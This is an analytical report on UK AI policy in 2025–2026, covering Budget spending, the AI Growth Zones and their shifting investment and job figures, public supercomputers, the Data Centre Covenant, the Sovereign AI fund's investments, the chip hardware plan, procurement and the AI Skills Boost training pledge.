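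The package also included the £5 million for each Growth Zone that she had already announced in January, which would now pay for local training too. She didn't say how much the other items would cost, except for BridgeAI, so it is hard to tell how much of the £200 million was new.

BridgeAI changed as it grew. In June, Kendall described it as "matching British companies with British AI", a phrase she had not used at Bloomberg. This would help British AI firms find customers, which fits her calls since April for greater control over technology. But it could also slow adoption, because a small manufacturer that wants to start using AI next month will often do best with an American product its staff already know. A scheme that steers it towards a British supplier has to find an equally good product.

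The June package was at least about adoption. When Reeves took up the G7 aim in March, she said Britain would "win the AI adoption race" and announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing, but none of the main items would help an ordinary business use AI. About £2 billion was for quantum technology, and the other £500 million was the Sovereign AI money.

### The October 2026 Budget

John Healey, Chancellor in Burnham's new government, provided the next large sum, more than £700 million for AI, in his first Budget on 28 October 2026, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) in City AM. He had announced much of it four days earlier in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

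Most of the money was for security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield"
- £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls
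- £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services

These come to £479 million, or about two thirds of the total. Healey gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI fund and £10 million a year to research on how AI will change jobs. He also promised new work on chip design in Edinburgh and a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent.

The Treasury presented the security spending as a way to "help drive adoption", arguing that firms will use AI more if the systems they depend on are safe. Interviews by DSIT's researchers give this some support, since data security was one of the worries businesses raised most often. But most of those businesses said their concerns had not stopped or delayed their use of AI. The threats themselves may well justify the spending, even if it does little for adoption. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, welcomed the emphasis on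 safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance.

The Treasury did restate the potential economic gain. It cited estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, the low estimate would leave output per hour about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the high one about 14%.

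## AI Growth Zones and public computing power

When Kendall said the government had delivered three quarters of the Action Plan, she was rounding down. DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, counts 38 of the 50 actions as met, or 76%. Number 10's data science team built a public dashboard to track them, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

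"Met" means that the government did what it had promised, which is sometimes only the first step. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is a finished project, which the government launched in July 2025. The government had also designated five AI Growth Zones and presented this as an achievement, but in the same report it listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

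The technology trade body techUK welcomed the report but titled its response *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded 38 out of 50 as "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

### From designation to a running data centre

In April 2025 ministers told investors and local authorities how to bid for a zone. They hoped building would start by the end of that year, according to a DSIT press release (2025). Designation does not itself give a site planning permission or electricity, but DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out the help that comes with it. Each zone has an account manager in a new Delivery Unit and a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials.

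Most planning applications still go to the local council. DSIT set aside £4.5 million for a national team of specialists to help councils assess them. Ministers can protect land for a zone, or take over an application and decide it themselves. A few very large projects need national consent, which should take about 18 months. The government hoped to cut that to 12. But these reforms mostly cover England, and three of the five zones are in Wales or Scotland, where the devolved governments run planning.

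DSIT called slow connections to the electricity grid the "single biggest blocker" for the zones. Many developers in the queue have asked for power they may never use, so the government proposed to remove speculative projects and offer the freed capacity to zones and other priority schemes. It would also reserve capacity at particular points on the grid, and might let developers build their own high-voltage lines. DSIT thought these measures together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

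The UK government set out the details in a consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, last updated in March 2026. That month a peer asked about reports that Ofgem, the energy regulator, thought applications from data centres exceeded "even the most ambitious demand forecasts". Whitehead (2026), replying for the government in *Energy*, pointed to the same reforms.

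Some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the grid can carry south, which costs the system money, and a nearby data centre can use some of the surplus. DSIT said a 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year. That figure is about right at the Scottish rate if the site uses three quarters of its maximum power on average.

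Of the five zones, only Lanarkshire and the North East qualify for the discount. The North East is therefore the only zone that gets both the cheaper electricity and the English planning reforms.

### £100 billion or £28.2 billion

At Bloomberg, Kendall said the four zones launched so far would create more than 10,000 jobs and generate £100 billion of investment. The next day's report listed five zones, with more than 15,000 jobs and £28.2 billion of investment. Its investment figure was almost £72 billion lower than Kendall's, although it covered one more zone.

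The £100 billion figure comes from *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, in which DSIT estimated that its reforms could attract "up to £100 billion of additional investment" across the whole programme, including zones it had not yet chosen. Kendall dropped "up to" and applied the figure to four named zones.

The £28.2 billion appears to be the sum of three announcements:

- **North East:** the investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to a site at Cambois, near Blyth, according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*.
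- **South Wales:** the UK government (2025) expected about £10 billion across eight sites.
- **Lanarkshire:** the developers would invest £8.2 billion, according to a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026).

The government did not publish this calculation with the total, but the result matches exactly. It includes nothing for Culham or North Wales, which may be why the statement to Parliament says "at least £28 billion".

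The two figures are compatible, because £28.2 billion is what companies have promised for three zones and £100 billion is the most that ministers hoped the programme might attract. Kendall's version doesn't fit them, because the four zones she named had far less than £100 billion in promised investment. Even with a possible further £20 billion mentioned by the North East authority, the total is less than half of her figure.

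Nobody had promised that £20 billion either. In reply to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, DSIT described it as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the zones who advised the group, reports the exchange.

The total kept changing after January. In March Kendall told the Commons that the zones were unlocking £40 billion, according to Hansard. In May Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords, went back to "over £28 billion" and described this money as "committed" (Lloyd, 2026, *AI Growth Zones*).

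| Date | Source | Zones | Jobs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | DSIT | Whole programme | More than 10,000 | Up to £100 billion |
| 28 January 2026 | Kendall at Bloomberg | 4 | More than 10,000 | £100 billion |
| 29 January 2026 | *AI Opportunities Action Plan* | 5 | More than 15,000 | £28.2 billion |
| 29 January 2026 | Statement to UK Parliament | 5 | Up to 15,000 | At least £28 billion |
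| March 2026 | Kendall in Hansard | 5 | 15,000 | £40 billion |
| May 2026 | Lloyd | 5 | Not given | Over £28 billion |

### How many of the jobs would last

On 29 January the government told the public to expect "more than" 15,000 jobs and told Parliament to expect "up to" 15,000. Most of these jobs trace back to one company. The campaign group Foxglove (2026) asked where the government had found its earlier figure of 4,000 jobs for the North East. Ministers had cited Northumberland County Council, which got the number from QTS, the developer of the Cambois site.

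DSIT then used Cambois to estimate the number of jobs in South Wales, as its *Our response to your freedom of information request* (2025) explains. QTS's Cambois site should create 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational ones. Officials scaled these figures up because the South Wales sites would have more capacity, and applied a multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.6 to include jobs at suppliers and in the wider economy. This gave an estimate of "more than 5,000" jobs.

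If South Wales has the same mix of work as Cambois, only about 500 to 800 of the 5,000 jobs would be permanent posts at the data centres. The exact figure depends on whether the multiplier includes the direct jobs.

EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT also scaled down the North East figure to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire, and commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales. QTS had a reason to give a generous estimate because it was seeking permission to build, though a developer may well know best how many people it needs. Scaling by capacity is also a problem, because a data centre with twice the power does not need twice as many security guards.

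DSIT checked its estimate against American research, which found that a typical data centre employed 1,688 local workers during construction and supported 157 jobs afterwards. The link in DSIT's letter has a ChatGPT tracking tag, so an official probably found the research with the chatbot. The comparison supports the idea that large sites employ many builders, but it also suggests that they support fewer than one lasting job for every ten construction jobs.

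In February 2026 an MP asked for the jobs in each zone to be split into construction, permanent and indirect. Narayan (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*, repeated the total of 15,000 without a breakdown. Construction jobs are still worth having, especially if work on a zone continues for ten years, but a town that expects thousands of permanent technology jobs will be disappointed. Local tax may matter more, because English councils can keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years. DSIT put this at roughly £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

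### The zones by December 2026

Lloyd told the Lords in May that delivery was "underway across multiple sites", but did not say which. The evidence of delivery is stronger for some zones than for others.

Ten large data centres in the **North East** received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government designated the zone there. EuropeanPowell concludes that the zone is merely an existing project under a new name. That is fair as far as planning permission goes, but the developer can still gain from cheaper electricity and help with the grid.

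In **Lanarkshire**, the Scottish company DataVita and the American cloud company CoreWeave plan up to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. The developers also promised £540 million over 15 years for local skills, clubs, charities and food banks. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new investment and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell. The £300 million is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion, even if all of it counts towards that total.

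The **South Wales** zone has eight sites along the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend, including a former Ford engine plant. The **North Wales** zone is on Anglesey, where the government wants data centres near planned small nuclear reactors. Lloyd listed both as announced in May but did not report separately on their progress.

On 30 November 2026, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) still described **Culham**, in Oxfordshire, as one of three local data centre "plans", and reported some local opposition to them. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), based at Culham, has a supercomputer called SUNRISE. In September, UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced a link between SUNRISE and an American research system. But SUNRISE is for fusion research, so it does not show that work on the zone's data centre has begun.

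Kendall had promised more zones "very soon", and the Lanarkshire zone followed the next day. In March she said an East Midlands bid was under active consideration, but EuropeanPowell still counted five zones in late October.

Power also remained a problem outside the programme's announcements. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported in September that one major project might not get enough electricity this decade. Chen's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (2026) reported that the growth minister still said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure".

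### The public supercomputers

The Growth Zones are mainly for private companies. The AI Research Resource is public and gives researchers, start-ups and other businesses free use of powerful computers. Kendall said the government was expanding it twentyfold.

DSIT measures public computing power in exaFLOPs, or billion billion calculations per second. The infographic version of *AI Opportunities Action Plan* shows capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. The promised twentyfold increase therefore starts from 21 exaFLOPs, after Isambard-AI came into use. DSIT nevertheless cited Isambard-AI as evidence that it was "already making good" on that promise. The machine accounts for much of the tenfold rise in 2025, but by DSIT's figures almost all of the promised expansion was still to come.

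Kendall put the cost of the twentyfold expansion at £1 billion, while Starmer put it at £2 billion in his foreword to the progress report. The figures probably cover different things. Kendall was describing the AI Research Resource alone. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government committed £2 billion to AI infrastructure over the rest of the decade (PublicTechnology, 2025), which could include other projects such as the £750 million Edinburgh supercomputer. That project would account for most of the difference. But Starmer tied the whole £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion, which made the expansion look twice as well funded as it did in Kendall's speech.

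According to the progress report, the government also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity for the AI Research Resource. It promised to buy equipment that would increase supercomputer capacity sixfold by spring 2026 at the University of Cambridge, which already had a machine called DAWN. Total capacity in 2024 was about 2 exaFLOPs, so six times DAWN's share would be at most about 12 exaFLOPs, or roughly 3% of the 2030 target, and later purchases will have to be far larger to meet it.

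Edinburgh's machine is to be the country's next national supercomputer. Its planned uses extend well beyond AI to fields such as aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery. Construction began in earnest in 2026. In September, with the computer still to be installed, Narayan signed the beam that completed the building's frame, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), an announcement from EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine.

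### Electricity, water and local consent

Energy UK's *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) cites projections that data centres could use 12% of Britain's electricity by 2050. Ministers argue that this demand can help other customers because new users share the fixed costs of the grid, and data centres in Scotland can use wind power that would otherwise go to waste.

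Campaigners point to Ireland, where data centres used 23% of all electricity in 2025. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), Paul Murphy, an Irish opposition politician, said that data centres had taken up all the renewable power the country had added since 2017. Some Irish operators now generate their own electricity from gas, and Alexander reports that developers of several British projects are considering doing the same. The British government said it would allow exceptions to clean power "only in extremely limited circumstances".

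A Scottish data centre can use surplus wind power when winds are strong, but it also needs electricity when the wind drops. Whether it lowers bills and emissions depends on what supplies it then, and on how much new clean power Britain builds.

A data centre's water use depends on its cooling design. Matt Evans told a parliamentary committee that there was a loose trade-off between water and electricity, because cooling with less water can use more power. He said the trade-off was narrowing as cooling improved and that the industry was moving away from water. That is encouraging for new sites, but a lower national average would not help a town whose own supply is short.

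Residents also had little say in where the zones went. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met only two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas as zones. Kendall met one of them, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, on the day she announced the zone there.

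Most of the meetings were with businesses, which is not surprising because ministers need to talk to the companies that will pay for the data centres. But the researchers also found that neither ministers nor the most senior officials had met any environmental groups, and that the government had published no national assessment of the zones' environmental and social effects. They called for a pause on new zones and AI data centres until there were stricter rules.

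### The Data Centre Covenant

Burnham's government rejected a pause and offered developers a bargain instead. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October Budget, estimated that Britain needed 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. A source at NESO, the electricity system operator, told Alexander that its scenarios had 4 to 6 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds connected by 2030. The Treasury's goal is therefore at or beyond the top of that range.

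Data centres that want extra government help must pass five tests:

1. They must pay their fair share of energy costs and support clean power and a reliable grid.
2. They should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with substantial investment linked to the size of the development.
3. They should limit water use, reuse waste heat where practical and report each year on energy and water.
4. They should create lasting jobs, offer paid apprenticeships and favour British suppliers.
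5. They should strengthen Britain's security.

In return, a "ministerial control centre" will speed up planning and access to power, partly by reserving grid connections. Other data centres are only encouraged to meet the tests. In *Data Centre Covenant*, Woollacott (2026) asked whether the scheme would make much difference.

It gives ministers some leverage, because developers need a quick grid connection most. It also answers several of the complaints about the zones. The government wants jobs that "last beyond construction", and Western, an employment minister, confirmed in an answer to an MP (*Employment*, 2026) that the government would expect apprenticeships from data centres receiving help.

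The tests are weak on detail. They set no minimum number of permanent jobs, and "substantial" local investment is open to wide interpretation. The efficiency standard is more exact. For every 1.3 units of electricity a new site uses, at least one must go to the computers, leaving no more than 0.3 for cooling and other overheads. But the standard does not limit total electricity use, so a very large data centre could meet it and still put great strain on the grid.

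Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". She objected particularly to the priority it gives data centres for power. Denmark, by contrast, has put data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections.

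## The Sovereign AI Unit and support for British AI firms

At Bloomberg, Kendall addressed the common complaint that Britain is good at starting technology companies but too often loses them as they grow, especially to the US. She thought this overlooked successes such as Wayve, which makes self-driving technology, but she still promised help. Founders can usually raise their first few million pounds in Britain, but companies that need hundreds of millions are more likely to find the money in the US, and their head offices, share listings or best jobs may move there too.

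In *24 Months*, an essay she published while still in office, Kendall described how British internet and mobile phone companies had sold early, moved abroad or lost to rivals whose governments backed them more, so the profits and taxes went elsewhere. Britain also lost influence. When her department tried to make social media safer for children, it had to negotiate with companies that answered to lawmakers "an ocean away". She wanted Britain to build a trillion-pound AI company so that the country would have a say in decisions about AI.

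Her favourite precedent was Inmos, a Bristol chip company in which James Callaghan's Labour government invested £50 million in the 1970s. Former Inmos staff later helped to build Arm, which Kendall called Britain's most valuable company. Arm's chip architecture is in 99% of the world's smartphones. Public money can help create a great company, but it is hard for Britain to keep one. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and later listed it in New York.

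### Who decides

The government's main answer was the Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by James Wise, with up to £500 million. Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026 at an event hosted by Wayve. She said its promised "maximum autonomy" meant that an investment committee would choose the companies "free from political interference" (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). She complained that government usually passed decisions between too many departments and people without the right experience.

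According to Sovereign AI's published strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund invests on market terms alongside private investors and has "delegated authority". This normally means that a public body can commit money without asking a minister to approve each deal.

This autonomy covers the choice of companies but not the fund's budget or broad direction. In May the fund listed five areas of interest: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of AI model, and AI governance and safety. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, added robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. This division between ministers and the fund is sensible, because elected ministers should decide what public money is for but have no special talent for picking start-ups. But a committee that relies on ministers for its next budget may find it hard to turn down a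 company they admire.

The break-up of DSIT has also brought more departments into the fund's work. The fund moved to the business department, the Cabinet Office publishes many of its announcements, and the Treasury launched its purchasing scheme.

According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the government wants a return for the taxpayer. But it doesn't publish the size of individual investments, which it considers commercially sensitive. This makes it harder for the public to judge how well the fund spends its money. Private venture funds also keep such figures from the public, but they report to their investors, and this fund's investors are taxpayers. Ministers could publish the total invested and the value of the whole portfolio each year without revealing the price of any one deal.

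Those totals would matter more than how any single company performs. Venture funds expect many investments to fail and a few large successes to pay for them. Kendall warned in *24 Months* that "some of its bets will fail" and promised to keep backing the team when they did. Without the totals, nobody outside government can tell whether the gains cover the losses.

### What the fund offers

Sovereign AI's *Our mission* gives the usual size of an investment as £1 million to £10 million. The launch press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, sets out the rest of the offer:

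- up to 1 million hours of free time on GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models, in the public supercomputers
- visa decisions within one working day, with the first ten visas free for research staff
- help with getting government data, early public contracts and product testing
- research funding, including grants to create new datasets

Kendall added that the fund would pay the legal fees of companies that moved their registration to Britain.

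A million GPU hours equals about 114 chips running continuously for a year. That is valuable to a company with a few dozen staff, though small beside what the largest AI companies use. Six start-ups received computing time at the launch: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In return, several of them gave the fund a right of first refusal, which gives it a chance to invest when they next raise money. This is a cheap way for the state to gain from a company's success, since it can see what the company does with the computing time before buying shares.

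The government put the fund's research support at £282 million. If this comes out of the £500 million, £218 million remains for buying shares. 150sec reports that the fund planned to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies, which would make the average investment roughly £4 million to £5 million.

### The investments

By the end of November 2026 the fund had bought shares in at least seven companies.

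| Company | What it does | Announced | Size of the whole funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that makes different kinds of chip work together | 16 April | Not given |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | 27 April | $1.1 billion |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | 12 May | Not given |
| CuspAI | AI for designing new materials | By August | Not given |
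| OLIX | Chips for running AI models | 30 July | "Nine-figure" |
| Augur | Detection of unusual behaviour across cameras and other sensors | 14 October | Not given |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | 23 November | $70 million |

The fund made about one of these investments a month. At that rate, it would take roughly four years to reach 40 to 50 companies. The pace is fast for a public body, and Kendall said at the launch that the team had done in weeks what some venture funds would be proud to do in a year.

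Ineffable is the clearest example of how little the fund's money may matter. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world champion at Go. Kendall said in June that the company's $1.1 billion seed round, or first major fundraising, was the largest in European history. The fund and the state-owned British Business Bank both contributed, according to the announcement *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If the fund put in £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied just over 1% of the money. Silver would probably have raised the rest without it, though quick visas may have helped him hire.

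Agon is a better fit for a small fund. The round valued the company at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology with both civil and military uses, also invested. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) notes that the government did not disclose how much either fund contributed. An investment of £10 million would be nearly a fifth of the round but would buy only about 3% of the company.

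Augur received computing time as well as money. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) reports that the fund gave the company access to Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* explains that Augur will use the supercomputer to train its system on data from many cameras at once. Security was not among the five areas in the fund's May strategy, although the fund had said it would update the list.

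Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic in 2021, but the government's announcement, *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, stresses that Isomorphic began in London and has its headquarters there. The fund does not require British ownership. According to *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, the OLIX announcement, a start-up need only have its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff in Britain.

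That test makes sense if the aim is to create jobs and keep researchers in the country. It does less to secure the control Kendall wanted, because foreign shareholders can own a company that passes it. A stake of a few per cent would not normally let the government stop a sale, though ministers have separate powers to block takeovers that threaten national security.

The fund describes its investments as mainly early-stage, but Kendall said Britain loses companies at a later stage. She expected the British Business Bank, which invests £2 billion a year, to help companies grow after their early stages. Whether British firms stay may therefore depend more on the bank than on the fund, although the fund received most of the publicity.

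### £500 million against $194 billion

Kendall became more critical of the sums involved after leaving office. In *Prepare or decline*, published on 30 November, Kendall (2026) wrote that American venture investment in AI had been $194 billion the year before, more than six times the total for Britain and the European Union combined. She concluded that Britain urgently needed to "up our game".

The fund's £500 million is about $653 million at $1.306 to the pound, the rate on 25 November 2026. American investors put almost 300 times as much into AI companies in one year. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) converted the sum to $675 million in May, when the pound was stronger, but this barely changes the comparison.

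This comparison is unfair because the fund adds public money to a private market. Private investors put about $7.9 billion into British AI companies in 2025, and American companies received about 25 times as much. The US has about five times as many people, so it invested roughly five times as much per head. That is still a large gap, but without matching total American spending, Britain could still meet its companies' needs if there were enough money for the few that could become very large.

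Other governments' announcements are hard to compare with Britain's. The law firm CMS mentions nearly C$1 billion from Canada for computing power and commercialisation, which is close to the British sum. It also mentions €200 billion from the European Union, but that figure includes private money the EU hopes to attract. CMS concedes that £500 million may look restrained, but considers the fund's structure notable.

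Kendall suggested giving Sovereign AI funding similar to that of the British Business Bank. She noted that Healey had promised £6 billion for shipbuilding, 12 times the fund's original budget, and argued that AI was at least as important. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that British technology executives, who had an obvious interest in such funding, wanted more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. By then, Kendall no longer ran a department.

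Britain has a limited number of companies that could use £100 million well, so a much bigger fund under pressure to spend would soon be paying high prices for weaker ones. Kendall's argument is stronger for later funding rounds, which are larger and have often lacked British investors.

### The AI Hardware Plan

In June 2026 the government published a £1.1 billion plan to support companies that design AI chips. At London Tech Week Kendall described four areas of spending:

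- £750 million for a supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip
- £150 million from the British Business Bank for a new fund run by Playground Global, an American investment firm
- £120 million for research, prototypes and testing
- £80 million for skills, including bursaries for 300 students in the first year, rising to 500 in the third

These add up to £1.1 billion, so more than two thirds of the plan is for one computer. In January Kendall had given the same sum, up to £750 million, for the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. She did not make clear in June whether the new machine was a separate project.

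The computer matters to start-ups because the government plans to spend £400 million of its budget on inference chips, which run finished AI models. It would commit £150 million in advance and spend the other £250 million later on the designs that proved most successful. Young reports that the £150 million was for chips from British start-ups.

An advance commitment promises a company a customer before its product is ready. A chip start-up needs a great deal of money to turn a design into a working chip, and investors hesitate because they don't know whether anyone will buy it. A promised order gives them a known buyer. The government takes on some of the risk. If it sets the technical standard too low, it could end up with chips that are slower or more expensive to run than Nvidia's.

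The British chip start-ups OLIX and Fractile had each recently raised $220 million, more than the whole £150 million commitment (about $196 million). For companies like these, a government order may be more useful as proof that their chips work in a real supercomputer than as a source of money.

Kendall said that the market for AI chips would be worth $1 trillion by the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. She did not explain why Britain should expect 5%. She argued more persuasively that there was now an opening for specialist chip firms, because AI companies increasingly use different chips for different tasks instead of one kind for almost everything.

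Playground's fund also shows how much British firms depend on American investors. The British Business Bank made its largest ever commitment to the fund, and Playground is opening an office in Britain, its first outside the US. This brings in expertise, including from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, but the managers deciding which British chip companies to back will work for an American firm.

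### Tax breaks and public contracts

The tax measures Kendall listed in January addressed three reasons firms leave the UK. The government doubled the eligibility limits for Enterprise Management Incentives, which let growing companies offer staff shares on favourable tax terms and so compete with richer employers for staff. It doubled the investment limits in the venture capital schemes, which give tax relief to people who back young companies. It also exempted shares in newly listed firms from stamp duty reserve tax for three years. Investors normally pay this 0.5% tax when they buy shares, so the exemption makes London slightly more attractive, though not enough to make up for a much higher valuation in New York.

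In June Kendall also promised legal reforms to channel pension money into British technology firms, according to *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* (Dina, 2026). These reforms could matter more than the tax breaks, because pension funds are large enough to invest in the later funding rounds, for which British companies often turn to American investors.

Kendall said in January that the government was changing its rules on public contracts so that more firms could win work and it could "buy British wherever we can". The most specific measure was a purchasing scheme run by Sovereign AI, which the government launched on 31 August, after she had left the post. Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record of larger rivals. Under the scheme, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies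 to fix public services* (2026), a public body sets a problem, and companies compete to develop and test a solution. They can receive some payment in advance and keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product elsewhere. The first four competitions covered NHS productivity, cheaper computing, military AI and the security of AI agents.

The Cabinet Office has since said that the scheme is worth £180 million and that the October Budget gave the Sovereign AI Fund an extra £140 million. The £140 million probably combines the £60 million the Treasury had announced for the fund with the £80 million increase in the purchasing scheme.

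Arondite and Doubleword became the scheme's first two winners on 2 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite won £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to give government access to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on computers in Britain. Together the contracts are worth less than 3% of the scheme's budget.

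Doubleword, which had already received computing time in April, shows how the different kinds of support can build on each other. Sovereign AI can give a company computing time, obtain an option to invest in it and then run a competition that the same company enters. A contract would raise the value of any shares the fund later owned, which is a good reason for people outside the fund to judge the bids.

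Two days before the first awards, Kendall wrote that the difficulty of winning government contracts was one of the biggest barriers British AI companies faced. She called for a target for buying British technology and wanted every department to explain how it would shift its spending. In January she had promised to buy British but had not set a target.

Some founders had trouble getting a hearing. One wrote under *24 Months* that two years of proposals and meetings, including attempts to reach Sovereign AI, had ended in a letter wishing the company success. The founder complained that nobody had assessed the product. This is one person's account, and officials may have had good reasons to turn the product down.

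### Reliance on American companies

While Kendall promised to back British firms, the government was also taking help from their American competitors. It accepted a donation from Meta, arranged for Anthropic to work on a free assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and had a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Dina reported in June that American companies still dominated the government's AI contracts.

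Free help can save public money and give people a better service sooner. But British start-ups can't undercut a free product, and every such arrangement removes a possible first contract of the kind Kendall said they needed. Officials who design a service around one company's model may also find it expensive to switch suppliers once the help is no longer free.

Tarek Nseir of Valliance told IT Brief UK that British companies' heavy reliance on American technology was "far from a bad thing", and that the real task was to help them get more out of suppliers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. His argument is persuasive for most businesses, but less so for essential public services. Nseir himself mentioned that OpenAI had pulled Stargate UK, its planned data-centre project, which shows how quickly an American company can change its plans for Britain.

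At London Tech Week Kendall gave much the same answer as at RUSI, that Britain should be "building the best as well as using the best". In *24 Months* she wrote that government should buy British "where British is best". That rule protects taxpayers from paying more for something worse, but it would change little in the market for large general-purpose models, where few British companies compete. It also makes it hard for a start-up to become the best if it needs a government contract to improve its product, because the product must already be the best to win the contract.

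Doubleword's contract partly addresses the risk of depending on foreign companies. If officials run open-weight models on British computers, no foreign company can switch the models off, but the officials would still depend on whoever trains the next version.

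## The pledge to train 10 million workers in AI skills

Training was Kendall's main answer to British firms' lack of AI expertise. According to *Free AI training for all*, only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. The government wanted to train 10 million people by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized firms.

The programme, AI Skills Boost, depends on companies that offer courses at their own expense. Eleven companies founded it with the government in 2025: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. Another 13 organisations joined in January 2026, including the NHS, Britain's biggest employer, and the bodies that represent councils and small businesses. The government said it raised the target from 7.5 million to 10 million because these partners had joined. PwC (2026), the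 consultancy that runs the programme's website, still gave the target as 7.5 million in its announcement that day, as did the heads of Accenture and Salesforce in the government's press release.

### From registration to badge

Learners start at the AI Skills Hub, a website that PwC designed with Innovate UK, and must create an account to see the course catalogue. The hub links to courses on the providers' own sites and hosts none itself.

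Fourteen of the hundreds of courses in the catalogue lead to a government-backed badge, according to *PwC named delivery partner for government’s AI Skills Boost programme*. They are free to any adult in the UK, and the shortest take less than 20 minutes. The lessons cover writing prompts for chatbots and using AI to draft text, create content and do routine office work. The catalogue's free courses include Gemini for Google Workspace, which teaches people to use Google's AI in its office software, and Amazon's Introduction to Generative AI.

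Skills England, the government's skills agency, checked the 14 courses against a new benchmark. Its chair, Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, lists the skills it covers:

- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- writing prompts and adjusting the settings of generative AI tools
- reading trends in data from simple AI dashboards
- automating routine tasks

Anyone who completes a course that meets the benchmark gets a virtual badge to put on a CV or social media profile. Smith writes that the badge confirms they have learned all four of these skills. That is a lot to learn in a very short course. A good teacher could demonstrate them in 20 minutes, but few people could then use them unaided. The badge shows an employer that the holder finished a course, but not whether they can use AI well.

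The benchmark meets a need, because Skills England's earlier research found that many employers, especially small ones, did not know what "AI skills" meant or what their staff should learn. But the agency worked "rapidly" with the technology companies whose courses it was assessing, and Smith does not describe any test of what learners could do after taking them.

### What the first million counts

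The UK government said the programme had already delivered one million courses. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer the government published on the day of the speech, gives the exact figure as 1,001,147. The 11 founding companies supplied the numbers themselves.

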